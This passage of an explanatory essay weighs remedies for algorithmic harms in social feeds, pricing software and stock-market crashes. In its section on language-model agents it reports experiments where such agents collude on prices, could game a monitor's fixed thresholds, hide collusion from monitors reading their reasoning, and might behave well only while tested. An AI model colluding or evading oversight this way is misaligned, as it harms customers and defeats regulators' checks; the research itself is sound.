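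In both renting and trading, a firm that hands decisions to a learning program can escape liability for offences that require a guilty mind, because there may be no agreement or intention to find. Lawmakers have responded with duties that don't depend on either. New York regulates a kind of tool, RealPage's settlement mostly regulates data, and the market access rule regulates controls. These duties make cases much easier to prove, but each covers only what its drafters thought to describe. Software that arrives at high rents using public data can satisfy RealPage's settlement, and separate programs that learn to stop undercutting each other satisfy all three.

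Duties to have controls are also weak in a crash because most controls protect the firm that has them. In 2010, the high-frequency traders limited their own risk, as a careful manager would want, by selling contracts when almost no one was buying. EU rules in force since 2018 come closest to covering how trading systems interact, since they require firms that trade by algorithm to prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market.

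## Which remedies follow from which classification

Shah and colleagues defined their four areas of risk to group harms that have similar remedies. One way to judge a label is therefore to ask whether its remedy would have stopped the harm in a real case.

Harms classified as misuse call for refusals, user vetting and monitoring, while those classified as misalignment call for a better objective and closer oversight. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest making systems more capable, not using them where the stakes are extreme, releasing them in stages and adding a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect. The remedy for structural risks is often a rule shared by all the parties involved.

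### When the label points to the wrong remedy

If Facebook had treated the anger in its 2018 feed as misuse, it would have looked for bad users, checked identities and banned trolls. Those steps work against spam and fake accounts, but the people arguing under BuzzFeed's list were mostly doing what Facebook invited users to do. The formula gave comments heavy weight, whoever wrote them, so removing every malicious user would not have stopped the software from promoting whatever made the remaining users argue.

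Treating the flash crash as misuse has the same weakness. Banning Sarao would have removed his fake orders, but the fund would still have sold 75,000 contracts into a market with too few buyers.

Remedies for mistakes suit the Knight Capital case well, since a safeguard on outgoing orders would probably have prevented most of the loss. In the German petrol market, a staged release would have given false reassurance. Margins in two-station areas rose only when both stations adopted the software, so a company that tested its program at one station in each area would have seen no rise.

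Correcting the objective doesn't help much there either. A station owner who bought software to raise profit would soon switch off a version with a different objective.

Classifying a harm as structural can also delay a remedy. If one company can make its own feed less hostile, it doesn't need to wait for an industry-wide rule.

### Changing what a feed ranks by

A platform that wants a different objective has three main options. It can rank posts by what users say they want, by what a model predicts they would say in a survey, or by how widely people who usually disagree approve of a post, which is called bridging.

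The methods can favour different posts. In this invented example, the reader belongs to the first of two political camps:

| Post | Clicks per thousand views | Approval in the reader's camp | Approval in the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour about the other camp | 120 | 30% | 5% |
| Witty attack on the other camp | 100 | 75% | 10% |
| Guide to a tax form | 80 | 60% | 55% |
| Local news report | 60 | 65% | 60% |

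Ranking by clicks puts the rumour first. If the reader shares the camp's tastes, ranking by stated preference puts the witty attack first. A simple bridging rule, which scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates, puts the local news first.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by participants' stated preferences, using ratings the participants had already given. They found that this reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but might reinforce echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. They never ran the new ranking as a live feed, so they couldn't measure how much engagement it would lose. A live feed would also have too few ratings to work from, since people don't rate hundreds of posts a day.

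Survey-predicted value addresses the shortage of survey answers by training a model on the few a platform has. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their viewing time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explained in 2021 that a model then predicts the ratings of viewers who didn't answer.

In a 2020 test, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* that November that objectionable posts became less visible but people opened Facebook less often, and that the company then approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

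The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, which decides which user-written corrections to show beneath posts. It fits every rating of every note to a formula:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software infers the positions from patterns of agreement, so nobody has to label users as left or right. Suppose a note's position is +1. If raters at +1 like it and raters at −1 dislike it, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's helpfulness score doesn't rise. If both groups like it, their positions can't account for the agreement, so the score rises. The basic rule shows a note once its score reaches 0.40.

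Wojcik and colleagues (2022), who developed the system at Twitter, found that people who saw notes chosen this way were significantly less likely to reshare the posts they appeared under. The standard is so demanding that the great majority of proposed notes never appear. A feed that ranked everything this way could also bury a minority's justified complaint if most other people didn't share it.

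The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives more direct evidence about feeds, since it reported lower polarization without a loss of engagement. But its rankers used different methods, so that result doesn't show that bridging in particular works.

A company has some reason to adopt such rankings voluntarily. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reviewed public evidence with people from industry and universities and concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding survey answers and measures of quality can keep even more of them. Short tests can miss this benefit. When Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, their visits fell at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than before.

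That reason no longer applies if a less hostile feed permanently reduces visits. Facebook's choice in 2020 suggests that a company will then pick the weaker version of the change, because a calmer public mostly benefits people who don't pay the company. Further change probably depends on a regulator, a court or advertisers.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

A pricing program's objective is harder to change, but a marketplace can change what the objective rewards. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied an online marketplace that shows each customer only the cheapest few sellers. A seller that charges too much isn't shown, so competing sellers cut their prices to cost.

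Customers pay for this with less choice. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where two sellers each have a cost of 1, showing only the cheaper one has these effects:

| How the sellers behave | Sellers shown | Price | Benefit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Both | 1.473 | 0.715 |
| Compete | Cheaper one | 1.000 | 1.005 |
| Collude fully | Both | 1.925 | 0.327 |
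| Collude fully | Cheaper one | 1.802 | 0.291 |

Customers' benefit is what the purchase is worth to them minus what they pay. The rule leaves them much better off if the sellers compete. If the sellers collude, the price falls a little, but not enough to make up for the missing product.

The rule makes collusion harder, but not by enough to matter much for programs that reprice every few minutes. To sustain full collusion, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.39 when both are on display and at least 0.5 when only one is. Programs that reprice this often have discount factors close to 1.

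Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a second rule that also depends on past prices. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra exposure in later periods, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.60. Under the simple rule, the other can punish it by charging 1.59 and taking all the customers. If the margin is 0.10, the other has to go below 1.50, which makes punishment expensive and cutting first more attractive. In theory, this makes full collusion unsustainable even for extremely patient sellers.

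Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested both rules on Q-learning programs. The simple rule lowered prices, but sometimes by too little to compensate customers for the lost variety. In other cases it raised customers' benefit, sometimes by more than 35%. The second rule cut prices much further and sometimes raised the benefit by more than 75%. The final version of their paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2023, likewise concludes that large gains may require rules that use past prices and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the programs from taking turns on display and sharing the profit.

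The unequal treatment is a drawback, because a seller could match the favoured price and still stay hidden. But a marketplace may want the rule anyway, because the rule can raise its profit, depending on how it charges sellers.

No marketplace controls which petrol stations drivers can see. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a public database that supplies comparison apps. Drivers can sort stations by price, yet margins still rose. Governments can also restrict prices directly. Since 2011, Austria has let stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time.

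### Auditing the profit a seller passes up

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that works without a marketplace. The test uses regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging a different price while everyone else behaved as they did.

Suppose two sellers in Calvano's market both charge 1.925. Each earns 0.3375 per period but could have earned 0.4117 by charging 1.662 while the other stayed at 1.925, so its regret is 0.0742. If both charge 1.473, neither could have earned more by changing its price alone, and their regret is zero. An audit with a tolerance of, say, 0.02 would fail the first pair and pass the second.

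The calculation deliberately leaves out what the rival would have done next, so a seller can't defend its high price by arguing that a cut would have started a price war. Turner thought a court could not sensibly order a business to ignore its rival's likely reaction, but a programmer can write software that ignores it. The audit also doesn't depend on why prices are high, so the programs in the example of collusion by mistake would have regret too, although they never threatened anyone.

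Each seller can pass a data audit regardless of what its rivals do. Prices may also move together for innocent reasons, such as hotels charging more on weekdays when business travellers arrive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that some known families of algorithms provably reach competitive prices, but sellers may have other good ones. An audit would not force them to choose from an approved list.

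The form of regret matters. A seller passes a weaker test if no single fixed price would have earned more over the whole record. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), two standard algorithms that satisfy this test reached competitive prices in simulations lasting a million rounds, but the paper also proves that the test permits arbitrarily high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show how one seller could steer another into high prices while both passed it. They therefore use calibrated regret, which checks, for each price a seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in those same rounds.

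An auditor can't observe how many customers would have bought at prices the seller didn't charge. The original method estimates this from random variation, so every price must have some chance of being charged. The 2025 version lets sellers rule out some prices and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. With *k* possible prices, a highest price *p*, a tolerance *r*, a minimum probability *m* for each price in use and an error rate *a*, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is:

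rounds = 2 × ln(2*k*²/*a*) × (*kp*/*r*)² × (1/*m* + 1)²

For ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.05, a minimum probability of 5% and an error rate of 5%, the audit needs about 293 million rounds by this formula. At one round a minute, that would take more than 550 years. A large online shop might collect that much data, but a petrol station could not. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may often be enough. Hartline and colleagues list finding a better bound as an open problem.

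A regulator also has to know roughly what a seller's costs are, which would mean investigating the business as well as its data. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the programs mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65. Using the first seller's true cost, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012. If the auditor thought the cost might be 0.3, the estimate dropped to about 0.003. With a tolerance of 0.006, the seller would then pass, even though nobody had given its program a false cost.

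Petrol is a favourable case in this respect, because wholesale prices are public. The shortage of data is a much bigger obstacle.

### Fines, warnings and certificates for language models

Owners of language-model agents can simply instruct them not to collude, but the evidence suggests that this isn't enough. Garra tested a warning and two stronger interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. On this scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

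| Intervention | Average price | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.582 | 0.24 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.508 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the size and persistence of the overcharge. The agents never learned the formula and saw only their reduced profits. The third seller chose random prices around the old competitive level, and its arrival lowered the competitive price itself to about 1.38. A regulator can't easily create a new competitor, so the finding on damages is more practical. Garra ran each condition only seven times, with one model.

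*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested public rules with automatic penalties. Two firms run by language models chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each taking over one good. A monitoring program checked their output for signs of collusion. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, and could face suspension. It could also earn back its good standing.

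A penalty deters collusion only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 and the monitor catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600.

Each regime had 90 runs across six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% of runs with a written ban in the firms' instructions, and under 6% of runs with the penalties. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the written ban than with no rules.

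These results are strong, but the monitor and the researchers both judged collusion by much the same signs: how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market became. A firm that restricted its output of both goods equally might keep prices high and escape notice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

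A regulator also cannot count on variety among models to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience or data brought high prices down, but in the *Institutional AI* experiment, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that AI reasoning agents should have to pass a test before making market decisions. Its experiments used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano's market. Two copies told only to maximise profit charged 1.669 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, they charged 1.900 and earned less, so customers and firms were both worse off. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

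Fines had little effect in this experiment. Another copy of the model set them, usually at only a few per cent of profit. The contrast with *Institutional AI* suggests that penalties have to be large or closely tied to the overcharge, although the experiments also used different models and markets.

Altering the model's internal activity directly worked better. Strengthening a pattern associated with competitive choices while the model wrote its reasoning lowered the average price to 1.494, almost the competitive level. Reversing the change made the agents collude more than in any other experiment. A panel of seven language models read the agents' written reasoning and couldn't reliably tell the difference, so a regulator who relied on that reasoning could miss collusion.

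The paper therefore proposes to certify agents by their prices and profits. Testers would keep the tests secret, renew them often and run each agent against both collusive and competitive opponents. A certificate would apply to one set of instructions, and retraining the model would void it. The proposal is an outline, and no one has shown that agents that pass the tests would behave well in a real market.

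An agent might also recognise the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only under test conditions. Hartline and colleagues use the same scandal to argue for auditing data from real sales. The two approaches could complement each other, since certification can keep a bad agent off the market and an audit can catch one that passed the test anyway.

### Slowing or stopping a falling market

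Price bands and trading halts limit how far the market can move before people have time to react, without requiring a firm to change its program. The United States uses both.

Before 3:25 p.m., the market-wide circuit breakers stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The rules in force during the 2010 flash crash didn't stop trading, because as late as 2:45 p.m. they required a 20% fall. The index was more than 8% down at its lowest point that day, so the present rules would have stopped trading, but only after most of the fall.

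The rules for individual shares, known as limit up-limit down, began to take effect in 2013. They work as follows:

1. A central system averages the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It changes the reference price only when the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. The system sets an upper and a lower band around the reference price. For most large companies' shares, the bands are 5% away.
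3. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the bands.
4. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band, or the highest offer to buy climbs to the upper one, a 15-second clock starts.
5. If traders don't take up or withdraw the offers at the band in that time, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes. It restarts with an auction.

A large company's share with a reference price of $40 has bands at $38 and $42. If sellers cut their lowest offer to $38, buyers have 15 seconds to accept those offers before trading stops. If the five-minute average price falls to $39.80, the bands don't move, because the change is only 0.5%. If it falls to $39, they move to $37.05 and $40.95. Towards the end of the day the bands double in width, so a $40 share could trade between $36 and $44. Accenture's shares, which fell from about $40 to one cent in 2010, would have stopped near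 $38.

On 24 August 2015, US shares fell sharply at the opening on fears about China's economy. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by trading one against the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had paused or hadn't yet opened, so dealers couldn't tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases. Many pulled back from trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which triggered further pauses. The price bands prevented one-cent trades, but pausing securities one by one disrupted the trading that normally keeps their prices in line.

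Halts can also speed up selling if traders rush to get out before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders who had just sat through one halt had good reason to fear the next. Prices reached both levels on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

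The US circuit breakers had a better record in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days. The index closed further down on three of them and recovered somewhat on the fourth, but it never fell 13% on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped run the system they were judging, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

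A trading halt seems most useful when buyers have withdrawn because they distrust the prices on their screens, as in 2010. It can't do much about bad news that is true. There is also better evidence for stopping the whole market at once than for many separate pauses, at least when prices are falling across the market.

### Who has to act

| Remedy | Who must act | What they must know | Can one firm act without losing ground? |
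|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by surveys or bridging | The platform | What users value, or who usually disagrees with whom | Yes, until visits fall |
| Reward price cuts | The marketplace | Sellers' current and past prices | Yes, if its fees don't depend on high prices |
| Audit sellers' regret | A regulator | Prices, sales and plausible costs | A seller can comply alone but may give up high margins |
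| Penalise or certify pricing agents | A regulator or marketplace | Market results, or behaviour in realistic tests | Not easily, if rivals escape the rules |
| Put a price limit on a large order | The firm that is selling | The lowest price it will accept | Yes, though the order may take longer |
| Set price bands and halts | All exchanges, under one regulator | Recent prices across the market | No, because trading moves elsewhere |

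The last row describes a 2010 event in which the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but orders could still go to other exchanges that kept trading. Cryptocurrency exchanges had the same problem in October 2025 because no common rule required them all to pause together.

A price limit on the fund's order would have been far simpler than any rule for the whole market, and it would have protected the fund from selling at the worst prices. But the next careless seller might not set a limit, so a remedy for one firm doesn't replace the bands.

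The final table starts from the facts of a case, because two cases with the same label can need different remedies.

| Deciding facts | Remedy most likely to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person means harm, and stopping that person would prevent most of it | Block or prosecute that person | A fraudster who uses a chatbot to impersonate a bank |
| The operator dislikes the result and controls the objective | Change the objective and test for the side effect | OpenAI's sycophantic update |
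| The operator knows about the harm but profits from it | Impose a duty or liability from outside, then change the objective | Facebook's 2018 ranking, where a fix would have reduced engagement |
| The system lacked information that a simple check could supply | Test, release in stages and block faulty actions automatically | Knight Capital's update |
| Prices rise only when neighbouring sellers all use pricing software | Reward price cuts where a marketplace exists; otherwise restrict or audit every seller | German petrol stations |
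| Many programs work as intended but react to the same falling price | Apply price bands and halts on every exchange | The flash crash after 2:41 p.m. |
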